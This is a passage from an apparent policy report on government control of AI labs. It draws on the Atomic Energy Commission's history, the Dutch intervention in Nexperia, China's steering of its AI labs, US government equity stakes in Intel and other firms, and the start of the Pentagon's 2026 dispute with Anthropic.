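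The laboratories also worked to prevent accidental explosions. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. An engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designed most of the bombs' non-nuclear parts, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had kept one of them from exploding. Sandia then developed components that fail in a fire or crash before a stray current can reach the detonators. Its engineers spent years trying to persuade the military to refit older bombs. The Pentagon has listed 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Some of them scattered plutonium, but none caused a nuclear explosion.

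This success depended partly on the technology. Officials can weigh plutonium and count bombs to check whether any are missing, but copying model weights leaves the originals in place. The coded locks are a more encouraging precedent for AI because they protected a weapon even after someone had taken possession of it, but nobody has a reliable equivalent for stolen weights.

### Promoter and regulator

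The 1954 law made the AEC responsible for both encouraging companies to build civilian reactors and protecting the public from them. Walker and Wellock call these duties incompatible within one agency. In 1955 Willard Libby, a member of the AEC, feared that "this great benefit to mankind will be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". He and his colleagues knew that a bad accident could ruin the industry, so they had a reason to care about safety, but they worried more about discouraging investors.

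Under the AEC's licensing system, a company could start building a reactor once the AEC had "reasonable assurance" that it would be safe, and settle the remaining questions before applying to operate it. Officials knew that this approach was open to dispute, but thought the industry could not grow quickly without it. But by the time a company needed an operating licence, it would have spent most of the money, so the AEC would have found it very hard to refuse.

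A panel of part-time outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed each application for the AEC. In 1956 the panel had doubts about an experimental type of reactor that a group of utilities wanted to build on Lake Erie, near Detroit. The AEC granted a construction permit anyway and at first kept the panel's report from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by making the panel a statutory body and requiring it to publish its reports. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in October 1966, but nobody was hurt.

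In the 1960s the advisers criticised research on reactor safety, according to *Containing the Atom*, a history by the NRC, the agency that later took over reactor regulation. They complained that experiments with 30 grams of fuel revealed little about an accident in a full-sized reactor, and that much of the work did not concern the kinds of reactor that companies were building. One adviser privately called much of the programme a "boondoggle". Spending on the research rose from about $24 million in fiscal 1963 to an estimated $35.4 million in 1966, compared with a budget of $258.9 million for physical research in 1967, according to Physics Today (1966).

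The main hope for reactor safety research was the Loss-of-Fluid Test, a small reactor in Idaho in which researchers would deliberately cut off the cooling water. The AEC had hoped to have it ready in 1965, but by the middle of that year it had postponed the main test to April 1969. The first test with a working nuclear core took place only in December 1978, when dozens of commercial reactors were already running. The division that oversaw safety research also developed new reactors and had other priorities, and the AEC's commissioners took little interest because they believed that existing reactors were safe.

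In November 1965 the advisory panel warned in a public letter that the steel vessel around a reactor's core might burst and break through the containment building. It thought this very unlikely, but wanted better inspections and designs that could contain such a failure. For the first time, the AEC attached its own statement to a letter from the panel, stressing that it already had a safety programme. Manufacturers were openly hostile, and one insisted that the risk was zero. The AEC's regulatory staff nevertheless sided with the panel and in 1967 issued detailed standards for building and inspecting the vessels. By July 1968 the panel was satisfied with progress on the vessels' quality, but not with progress on designs to contain a failure.

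The advisers had independent careers and a legal right to review applications, and the AEC had to publish their reports. The AEC's own laboratory scientists had none of these protections. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, of the AEC-funded laboratory at Livermore, California, argued that if everyone received the permitted radiation dose, about 16,000 more Americans would die of cancer each year. They later doubled the figure. Tamplin lost most of his staff, and the AEC withdrew funding for Gofman's cancer research. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee put the most likely number at about 6,000. The two scientists' estimates were probably too high, but they were right that the limit was too loose. By then the AEC had proposed cutting the permitted emissions from power reactors about a hundredfold.

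Alvin Weinberg, the director of the Oak Ridge laboratory, lost his job in 1973 after pressing the AEC on reactor safety and disagreeing with it over which type of reactor to develop. The AEC had also held back a 1965 study which estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 45,000 people. It released the papers in 1973 under threat of a lawsuit.

### The AEC's break-up

By the early 1970s few people outside the industry trusted the AEC to judge the safety of a technology it was also promoting. The 1973 oil crisis gave Congress another reason to reorganise, because it wanted a single agency to research all forms of energy. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the AEC closed the following January. Its work passed to two agencies (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the licensing of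 civilian reactors. The Energy Research and Development Administration got the laboratories, reactor development and the weapons plants, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

The NRC (2014) argues that separating the regulator from the promoter made oversight of the industry credible. The NRC has a stake in that conclusion, but few people have proposed recombining the two roles. The 1974 law left a large gap in oversight because it gave the NRC no general power over the weapons plants. The agency that ran Hanford continued to set and enforce most of its own nuclear safety rules. In 1988, after years of revelations about contamination, Congress created an independent board to review safety at the weapons sites, but let it only make recommendations.

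## State control outside the United States: Nexperia and China's AI labs

In autumn 2025 the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker based in Nijmegen, without buying or confiscating it. Within weeks car makers were running short of chips, and a year later Nexperia had in effect split in two. China's AI labs offer a different comparison with American proposals, because the Chinese state has great influence over them but leaves most in private hands.

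### The order of 30 September 2025

Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips for cars and consumer electronics. Its factories in Germany and Britain produce silicon wafers, and plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut these into chips, then package and test them. It was once part of the Dutch company Philips. Chinese investors bought it in 2017, and the Chinese electronics company Wingtech acquired a majority in December 2019, according to a timeline that the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, sent to parliament (*Beantwoording verzoek over tijdslijn*, 2025). European governments were uneasy about the company. Britain forced it to sell a wafer factory in Newport, and Germany excluded it from subsidies. From late 2023 Nexperia discussed with the Dutch ministry how to ease these concerns.

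On 18 September 2025 the ministry began to receive warnings about Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who is also Wingtech's controlling shareholder. According to the warnings, he was moving money, technology and patents to a foreign company of his own, and planned to close or shrink the European sites once he had moved enough. On 25 September Karremans decided in principle to act, and he issued an order on 30 September.

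Karremans used the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had invoked since Parliament passed it in 1952. The original text, *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (Staatsblad, 1952), was meant for war, the threat of war and related emergencies. It lets a minister forbid the holder of a good from altering it, moving it or changing its use without written permission. "Goods" include intangible property, so the law covers patents and would arguably cover model weights too. If a holder breaks an order, the minister can have the change undone at the holder's expense, and the holder's staff must do the necessary work. The state must compensate holders for losses that an order causes. The law now also covers preparation for emergencies, the wording Karremans relied on.

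The order barred Nexperia for up to a year from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) says that the minister could block or reverse decisions that might harm the company, its future in Europe or the European supply chain. That is a broad reading of a law about keeping goods available, because the text easily supports a ban on moving machines or patents but less clearly supports a veto over personnel.

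This was a compulsion order, in the terms used for American measures. The owners kept their shares, and normal production and exports were to continue. Karremans wrote in a letter of 14 October that he had acted on no other country's instructions (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025). On 19 November he wrote to parliament again, saying that the order was expressly not a takeover and that reports of the Netherlands seizing control were wrong (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs). He was right about the order, but by then Wingtech had lost control of Nexperia by other means.

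### The court case

On 1 October, the day after the order, several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, which handles company disputes at the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, to investigate how Zhang was running the business. The court suspended him the next day. After hearings on 6 and 7 October, it appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator.

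This did not transfer ownership either. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* states that the shares "are and remain the property of Yuching Holding", a Wingtech subsidiary. The administrator votes all but one of the shares while the case lasts. Yuching keeps that one so that it can attend shareholders' meetings and receive shareholder information. Wingtech therefore keeps its financial stake but cannot choose Nexperia's managers. The American seizures of the 1940s left owners in much the same position, except that the people running Nexperia answer to a court rather than to a minister.

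The government says it had no part in Zhang's suspension, and the court said in February 2026 that the minister's order played no role in its decision. The two actions were legally separate but had some facts in common. The state joined the case to explain its order. The court ordered a full investigation partly because of signs that Nexperia had stopped keeping its agreements with the ministry. It also found that the company had handled a conflict of interest carelessly, and saw indications that Zhang, under the threat of US sanctions, had changed the strategy without consulting colleagues. The threat arose because the United States was extending its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms such as Wingtech. The court has not yet decided whether there was mismanagement.

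### China's response and the chip shortage

On 4 October China required export licences for everything that Nexperia's Chinese plants shipped to customers. This gave Beijing great leverage, because about 70 per cent of the chips Nexperia made in Europe went to China for finishing, according to the BBC's *China to ease chip export ban in new trade deal*. Nexperia's plants in Malaysia and the Philippines kept working but could not quickly replace the Chinese capacity.

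Nexperia's chips are cheap, but car makers cannot finish a car without them. Honda stopped production at a Mexican factory that makes the HR-V for North America, as Chan and Chan report in *A crisis at chipmaker Nexperia sent automakers scrambling*. On 29 October, the European car makers' association warned that its members might have to halt production within days (Transport Topics, 2025).

The United States and China then settled part of the Dutch dispute between themselves. After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced that China would let Nexperia's Chinese plants resume trade. Companies could apply for exemptions from the export controls. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) welcomed the news. On 19 November, once Chinese officials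 appeared to be granting exemptions, Karremans suspended his order as a gesture of goodwill. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites.

Beijing had made the minister retreat in seven weeks, but Zhang remained suspended and the administrator still controlled the votes. A court had ordered those measures, so the minister, Karremans, could not trade them away in a bargain with China over exports. He gave them as one reason why he could safely suspend his own order.

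### Two halves of a company

Chip supplies did not return to normal. Nexperia's Chinese divisions split from the European and South-East Asian ones, and each side tried to operate without the other. The head of the Chinese unit says in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) that the Dongguan plant in southern China, which had handled about 70 per cent of shipments before the dispute, began looking for other wafer suppliers in late 2025. Nexperia's Dutch managers have added capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and hired outside manufacturers.

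Both sides have lost a great deal of money. Nexperia removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts from 1 October 2025 because it no longer controlled them. It recorded $1.18 billion of one-off losses for the year on revenue of $2.04 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Before those losses it had operating income of about $414 million, so the European half was still a working business. Wingtech's revenue fell by 93 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, and its share price fell by more than 70 per cent between January and mid-November, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

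Courts in China and the Netherlands are now hearing the dispute and have issued conflicting orders. In May 2026 Wingtech sued in Dongguan for about $1.2 billion and to regain control of Nexperia. In August the court froze about $315 million of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related equipment business. Nexperia has sued Wingtech and Zhang in Amsterdam for $2 billion, alleging that they built a rival supply chain in China. Wingtech rejects all the allegations, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

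On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan and stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Wingtech says it could be fined up to €300 million. It plans to appeal and says the ruling has no force in China, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The ruling also lets the court-appointed officials ask investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says the officials have already proposed that it keep the Chinese companies and accept a minority stake in the rest, which it calls expropriation. The officials deny trying to expropriate anyone and say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's stake. If outside investors end up with a majority, a temporary measure will have led to a permanent change of ownership, although the buyer would not be the state.

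Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, still thought in November that the two halves could reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026). A reunion probably becomes less likely the longer they build separate supply chains.

The Dutch intervention seems to have achieved its narrow aim, since the European factories are still open and the patents, though still in dispute, have not been lost. It also helped cause the supply disruption that the minister wanted to prevent. Nobody can say how much of the damage came from the order and how much from the court case, because China's export controls followed both within four days. If Zhang really was about to empty the European sites, doing nothing would also have done harm.

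A government that took over an AI lab could face a similar problem with the lab's foreign operations. Google DeepMind is based in London, and American labs have offices and rent data centres abroad. An order from Washington would bind the American parent, but foreign courts could protect local staff, contracts and subsidiaries. Copies of weights on foreign servers would matter more than factories, because a breakaway group with a copy could run the model immediately. However, most of these sites are in allied countries and the labs' owners are mostly American, so no foreign government would have as strong a motive to resist as China had to defend Wingtech.

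### How Beijing steers its labs

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that "state steering" describes China's policy better than nationalisation. Officials have so many ways to influence a private lab that they rarely need to own it. Some of these powers are set out in published law, while others are known only from press reports.

Party organisations are the oldest of the published instruments. The Communist Party's constitution calls for a branch in any workplace with three or more party members, and company law obliges firms to support the branch's activities. The party committee decides major questions in a state-owned company, but in a private one it has the weaker formal role of seeing that the firm follows the law and party policy. Private managers who depend on official goodwill still have good reason to listen to it. Outsiders know little about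 how often these branches affect what an AI lab trains.

The state also holds small special shares in some technology companies. In 2021 state investors bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the Doubao chatbot, and gained one of the three seats on the subsidiary's board. Officials were then concerned mainly with news and video, but a director also sees the AI business. Local governments also buy ordinary stakes. In 2025 funds belonging to several cities invested in Zhipu, a Beijing lab. These investments give officials influence and provide the companies with money, while other owners keep most of the shares.

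Licensing gives officials more direct power over products. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. The regulator's published lists name hundreds of approved services. Much of the assessment concerns political content. The rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so a lab can train and test a dangerous system internally without this approval. By contrast, the American arrangements of 2026 are formally voluntary and focus on hacking and other dangerous abilities.

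Limits on travel by AI researchers are less well documented. Press reports in early 2025 said that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and that some staff at the AI lab DeepSeek had handed in their passports. The government published no such rule. The reports are plausible because China has long restricted travel by officials and employees of state companies, but they do not show how many AI researchers are affected.

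China's clearest recent intervention at a named company was to block Meta's purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents that began in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed that December to buy it for about $2 billion. The commerce ministry announced a review in January 2026, and in April the state planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to cancel it. According to press reports, officials stopped two of the founders from leaving China during the review. Manus builds on other companies' models and is not a frontier lab, so Beijing would presumably be at least as strict about a lab such as DeepSeek.

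The state also has power over the labs as a supplier and customer, according to the Cairo Review. The agency that supervises companies owned by the central government has been pushing them to build more computing capacity and support open-source projects. The current five-year plan provides for government purchases of computing services and for model evaluation. Labs short of chips have a reason to co-operate with whoever can supply more. The Cairo Review calls the result a "strategic exoskeleton" around an industry that remains private and competitive.

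### Whether nationalisation would only match China

Some American analysts regard Chinese labs as effectively nationalised already. On that view, nationalising American labs would merely put the two countries on equal terms.

China can stop a lab from selling itself to a foreign buyer, block a model's public release and probably prevent key staff from leaving the country. A Chinese lab that refused a serious request from the security services would have little chance in court, whereas Anthropic has been able to sue the Pentagon.

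But the Chinese state does not run most of these labs. Private managers hire the researchers, choose the technical approach and compete for customers. Many labs publish their model weights, which a government would be unlikely to allow if it regarded the models as secret weapons. American supporters of a national project want to keep weights secret. The known Chinese labs are therefore a poor template for a Manhattan Project, though China may have a secret programme elsewhere.

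The Cairo Review also finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in China's military industry, while Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency. American officials have alleged that DeepSeek helps the Chinese military, and Chinese secrecy makes both claims hard to check. Even so, the two countries' labs seem to differ less than the word "nationalised" implies.

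Fully nationalising AI labs would go further than China has gone. The US government could mostly match China's control over its AI labs without buying any. It already has a committee that can block foreign purchases, and in June 2026 it used export controls to take a model off the market. The remaining differences are mainly China's party branches, limits on travel and weak courts, which few Americans would want to copy.

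Beijing could take over an AI lab far more easily than Washington could, and its choice not to is some evidence that state ownership may not be worthwhile. The Cairo Review argues that Chinese leaders fear a state-owned lab would lose its best researchers and slow down. It cites official policies on researchers' pay, access to computing power and movement between companies and institutes. This explanation is persuasive, though Beijing's aims differ from those of Americans who favour nationalisation. Beijing wants AI used throughout the economy, and seems less worried about foreign spies copying models that Chinese labs often give away.

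### Whether Beijing would tighten its hold

An opposing argument is that an American takeover would lead China to do the same. The Cairo Review lists conditions that might lead Beijing to adopt harsher measures, including a war scare over Taiwan, a serious accident and an indispensable lab that resisted guidance. Perhaps the most important is evidence that American labs had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still relied on private firms with other priorities. Even then, it predicts that officials would start with tighter licensing, compulsory access to models, control over computing power and partnerships with state companies, and would take formal ownership only if those measures failed.

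Each government could plausibly see the other's controls as preparation for conflict and respond with its own. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts already read Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon as proof that Washington will not let private values limit its use of a strategic technology. This supports the argument but also weakens it, because if Beijing already assumes that the American labs work for the state, a formal takeover would do little to change its view. As with the risk of sabotage, the new owner's stated aims and conduct would matter more than the change of ownership.

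The cases from 2025 and 2026 suggest that Beijing intervenes when China stands to lose something it regards as its own. It acted within days when the Dutch government restricted Nexperia's Chinese owner, and it blocked the Manus deal when an American company was about to acquire Chinese technology. An American government that nationalised an American lab would take nothing from China, so these cases do not show that Beijing would copy it. The Cairo Review's expectation of tighter control is reasonable but remains a forecast.

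A US takeover of an American lab could also give the Chinese government a reason not to take over its own labs. Foreign companies that feared losing access to American models at short notice might switch to Chinese models that they can download and run themselves. The Cairo Review expects the restrictions on Fable 5 to have this effect, and state ownership of an American lab would probably strengthen it. China would benefit most if its labs still looked like ordinary businesses, because foreign customers worried about US government interference are unlikely to want a supplier owned by the Chinese government.

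## American government shareholdings, from Intel to the AI labs

The American government, like China's, now holds small stakes in many companies it considers strategic. It had stakes in 40 by mid-November 2026, according to Klaassen's *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026), and in 41 by 1 December, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. None was a frontier lab, but President Trump had talked since June about buying stakes in several.

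### How Washington became a shareholder

Between the 1950s and 2025, the government mostly took shares to rescue companies. It bought stakes in banks and General Motors during the financial crisis of 2008–09 and sold them afterwards, as Harrell explains in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (2025). Klaassen points out that the new stakes are not rescues and come with no plan to sell them.

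Officials usually ask for shares in return for something a company wants, such as a grant, a contract or permission for a merger. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give nine companies working on quantum computing about $2 billion in grants in exchange for shares, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*. The Defense Department took stock and warrants (rights to buy shares later on agreed terms) that would give it 15 per cent of MP Materials, a rare-earths miner. It also guaranteed the company a minimum price for some of its output. By 30 July 2026 the government had made 39 such deals worth $27.7 billion, 24 of them involving Commerce, according to Hillman's *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (2026).

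These counts are approximate because no agency publishes an official list, as Ehsan (2026) notes in *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*. The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* includes pending deals and warrants the government has not exercised, so the government does not yet own shares in every company on it.

### Intel

In August 2025 the struggling chip maker Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million shares to the Commerce Department at $20.47 each. The deal gave the government 9.9 per cent of the company for about $8.9 billion and made it Intel's largest shareholder. The government had already promised Intel most of that money as grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 programme to bring chip factories to the United States.

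Intel received the grants sooner, and Commerce agreed to treat most of Intel's obligations under them as discharged. Harrell thinks this violated the spirit of the act, because taxpayers got shares in place of a commitment to build factories. But Intel had repeatedly delayed its Ohio plant, so the commitment may not have been worth much.

The government has less formal say at Intel than most investors with a stake that size would expect. It has no board seat or special information rights, and it must vote with Intel's board on most matters, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026). About a third of the shares are in escrow until Intel meets targets under a Pentagon chip programme.

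The stake has done very well as an investment. It was worth as much as $61 billion before a market fall cut it to about $41 billion, according to 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting.

Intel agreed to the deal under pressure. Two weeks earlier, Trump had publicly demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. According to papers prepared for Intel's board, which a shareholder's lawsuit has since made public, a Commerce lawyer then told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" (Primack, 2026, *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*). The papers also warned that "rejection will have consequences" and advised the board to consider the benefits of a friend in the administration, who might help Intel find customers. This is Intel's side of the conversation, and the full meeting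 notes are still sealed at the company's request.

### U.S. Steel's golden share

Two months before the Intel deal, Trump allowed the Japanese company Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel on condition that the government received a golden share. The share has no conventional economic value, but it gives the government a permanent veto over some of the company's decisions, including moving its legal home abroad, reducing planned investment and relocating jobs. In September 2025, according to press reports, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after officials said they would use the veto. The government had justified the golden share on national security grounds, but within three months was using it to protect jobs.

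This share has a stronger legal basis than most of the others. A federal committee reviews foreign purchases of American companies, and Congress has let it impose "any agreement or condition" that reduces a risk to national security. Harrell sees nothing in that wording that rules out a golden share. However, the committee can act only when there is a foreign buyer. If a lab with American owners sold shares to other Americans, the committee would have nothing to review, and the government would need the lab's consent or a new law for a golden share.

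### Whether the stakes are lawful

Almost no American statute expressly lets an agency take shares in a company. The clearest exception is a 2018 law that allows the Development Finance Corporation, a federal development bank, to buy minority stakes. For other stakes, the administration relies on broadly worded laws that do not mention shares.

The CHIPS Act lets Commerce provide "financial assistance" to chip makers, and the department can make grants, contracts and "other transactions" on whatever terms it thinks appropriate. Harrell calls reading the Act to cover shares expansive but plausible. In 2022 Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed requiring Commerce to take equity or warrants from companies that received grants, but the Senate did not adopt their proposal. This is weak evidence against the Intel deal, because Congress only declined to make stakes compulsory and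 did not forbid them.

The Defense Department's legal case for holding shares is weaker. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) concludes that the department's stakes are probably unlawful. At the start of Trump's second term, the White House asked Congress to expressly authorise the department to buy shares. Congress did not, and the department began buying them anyway.

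At a Senate hearing, Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, asked for the legal basis. Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary responsible for industrial policy, replied that the department's lawyers had worked on providing justifications to Congress and that the department would submit them again. Roger Wicker, the committee's Republican chairman, asked how long that would take, and Cadenazzi would not say. Reed implied that the department had earlier relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA). The department has also cited a fund for strengthening defence suppliers.

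The DPA is better known for letting the president compel production, but it also lets him "make provision" for buying industrial resources and developing production. It does not mention equity. The department could argue that a company selling shares to raise capital is providing a "service" needed for production, but that stretches the meaning of the word. The act also requires the president to personally find a shortfall in a particular supply and notify Congress, and Congress must approve spending above $50 million unless the president waives the rule. Press found no sign that Trump had taken these steps. The supplier fund is no easier to rely on, because in December 2025 Congress listed the permitted ways of spending it and did not include buying shares.

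Press also argues, less convincingly, that the DPA's original section on requisitioning property would have been largely redundant if the rest of the act already let the government acquire interests in companies. Even if the government could buy from willing owners, it would still have needed that section to take property from unwilling ones.

A court can strike down an unlawful stake only if someone sues. A company that has accepted the government's money is unlikely to, so a signed agreement is very useful to the administration. Truman had no such agreement with the steel companies, and they went to court within hours of the seizure. At Intel, a shareholder, Richard Paisner, has sued the directors, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his department on the company's behalf (Paisner (2026), *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*). He calls the deal illegal and "extortionary", according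 to Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). A judge will hear the case on 10 December (Stan (2026), *'Rejection will have consequences'*).

Competitors might also sue. Federal law requires open competition for contracts, and a losing bidder can challenge an award. If the Pentagon owned part of OpenAI and then chose it over Anthropic for a contract, Anthropic could argue that the buyer had a financial interest in the winner. No court has yet ruled on such a case. The Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill would give one Pentagon office clear authority to take stakes in companies, and would limit the size of those stakes and the industries they cover.

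### Talk of stakes in the labs

On 5 June 2026 Trump confirmed a report that officials were considering stakes in the leading AI developers. He told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", making the public a partner of the companies. The idea came partly from OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it with the White House for more than a year. In April the company had proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI developers and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns to American households. OpenAI would donate shares to get it started.

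By July the talks were about a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI and were still at an early stage, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1 to 5 per cent. The shares would be a gift, so the government would not need money from Congress to buy them.

Sanders wants half of the large AI companies in public hands. Trump said the two of them "aren't that far apart" on economics, but the difference in scale is large. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, 5 per cent would be worth $50 billion. A fund that paid out 4 per cent of that each year would distribute $2 billion, or about $15 per American household. A half share would pay about $150 per household. It would also give the public half the votes if the shares carried voting rights, whereas OpenAI's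 offer seems to be mainly about sharing profits.

Anthropic did not make an offer like OpenAI's. Tech Times described the company in June as "sitting it out", and a month later PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that the two had not discussed a stake. Trump also named xAI, but neither xAI nor Google appears to have made such an offer.

In an interview published around 1 October, Trump was asked whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and answered "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). No agreement with any frontier lab had become public by early December. By then, attention had moved to the chip maker Nvidia, in which Trump had raised the idea of taking a stake. Senior White House officials said people should take him seriously.

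### What a stake would decide about a model release

Suppose a lab has one billion shares worth $1,000 each, or $1 trillion in all. Its managers want to release a model that officials think would help criminals break into computer networks. The government has no legal power over the release except through the shares it owns.

| Government's holding | Its votes | What it could do about the release | Its loss if a delay cut the lab's value by 5% |
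|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the shares, non-voting | None | Object, or sell | $5 billion |
| 10% of the shares, voting | 100 million out of a billion | Object, and vote against the directors at the next election | $5 billion |
| Golden share that covers model releases | None in ordinary elections | Refuse consent, which stops the release | Almost nothing |
| Golden share that does not cover them | None in ordinary elections | Object | Almost nothing |

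The voting stake would give the government limited power over a model's release, because shareholders elect directors but do not normally vote on products. If every share voted, the government would need more than 400 million of the other 900 million votes, about 44 per cent, to replace the board. By then the model would probably have been public for months. A stake like the one in Intel would give the government even less power, because it would have promised to support the board on most questions. Ordinary votes would also count for less at OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the structures they had adopted by 2025, a non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and a trust can choose most of Anthropic's.

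A golden share can stop a release immediately, but only if the agreement lists releases among the decisions that need consent. U.S. Steel's list was written for a steel company, so a lab's agreement would have to define a release and specify whether the veto also covers training a model or using it inside the company. A veto cannot make the lab act, so the government would need separate rights in the agreement to see test results or require better security.

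### Shareholder and regulator

A government that owned part of a lab would lose money whenever its own safety officials delayed one of the lab's models. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) lists regulatory conflicts among the questions that OpenAI's proposal raises.

The direct financial conflict of interest is probably smaller than it seems, because the federal government already takes 21 per cent of a company's taxable profits. If a lab made $10 billion in taxable profit and paid out everything left after tax, a tenth of the shares would bring the government $790 million on top of $2.1 billion in tax. That would raise its share of the profits from 21 to about 29 per cent, strengthening an incentive to be lenient that it already has.

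Favouritism is a more serious risk. The Treasury collects tax from whichever lab succeeds, but a stake in OpenAI alone would pay only if OpenAI did well. Officials would have a reason to approve its models faster than Anthropic's, and Anthropic would suspect favouritism even when there was none. A fund with equal stakes in every lab would largely avoid this problem, though all the labs could then argue that strict rules were costing the public money.

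Politics may matter more than revenue. Trump regularly boasts about the rise in Intel's share price, and a president who does that will not welcome a safety decision that lowers it. If households received a yearly payment from the labs' profits, voters might also object to safety decisions that reduced it. The Atomic Energy Commission held no shares in the power companies it licensed, but it still worried that strict rules would hold back the industry it was promoting.

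Two recent cases suggest that the government will trade public aims for money. The Commerce Department released Intel from most of its grant obligations in a deal that gave the government shares. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell more powerful chips to China if the government received a quarter of the revenue, although export controls on those chips exist for security reasons. He may have had other reasons for allowing the sales, and neither case involved AI safety testing. Still, a lab under pressure from regulators could reasonably conclude that offering shares might help.

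Supporters of public stakes can reply that owners learn things regulators do not. A government director would hear about a large training run when the board approved its budget, perhaps a year before anyone submitted the model for testing. A shareholder also loses money if a model causes a disaster, and a government can wait longer for its profits than most investors. With enough votes, the government could support managers who wanted to delay a release against investors who opposed the delay.

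These benefits depend on terms that the government did not obtain at Intel. It already learns more about the labs' models through voluntary testing agreements than it learns about Intel as a shareholder. Its influence over Intel's board came from its control of grants and its ability to help Intel find customers, both of which it had before it owned any shares. It also did not need shares to impose export controls on Anthropic's models.

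For a government mainly concerned with safety, a golden share with a right to information would be better than a tenth of the profits. Officials would have a veto and would lose very little by using it. But a president could still withhold consent until a lab did some unrelated favour, and later presidents with different aims would inherit the veto. Progressives are already considering how to use the stakes Trump has acquired if they win in 2028, according to Mueller's *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (2026).

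## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to change the terms on which Anthropic supplied its AI model, Claude, to the armed forces. The government, which owned no part of the company, relied on its position as a customer, on a threat to use the Defense Production Act (DPA), and finally on a finding that Anthropic endangered national security. Anthropic refused the terms and sued. It has since won in one federal court and lost in another.

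### From negotiation to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for the public. Agencies could use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare", in which the AI would choose targets and attack them.

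These two limits were only written terms. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the most detailed public account of the dispute, Anthropic hands over a copy of the model, which then runs on systems the company cannot see into. Anthropic would probably not have known if the Pentagon had broken the terms, and it could not have switched the model off.

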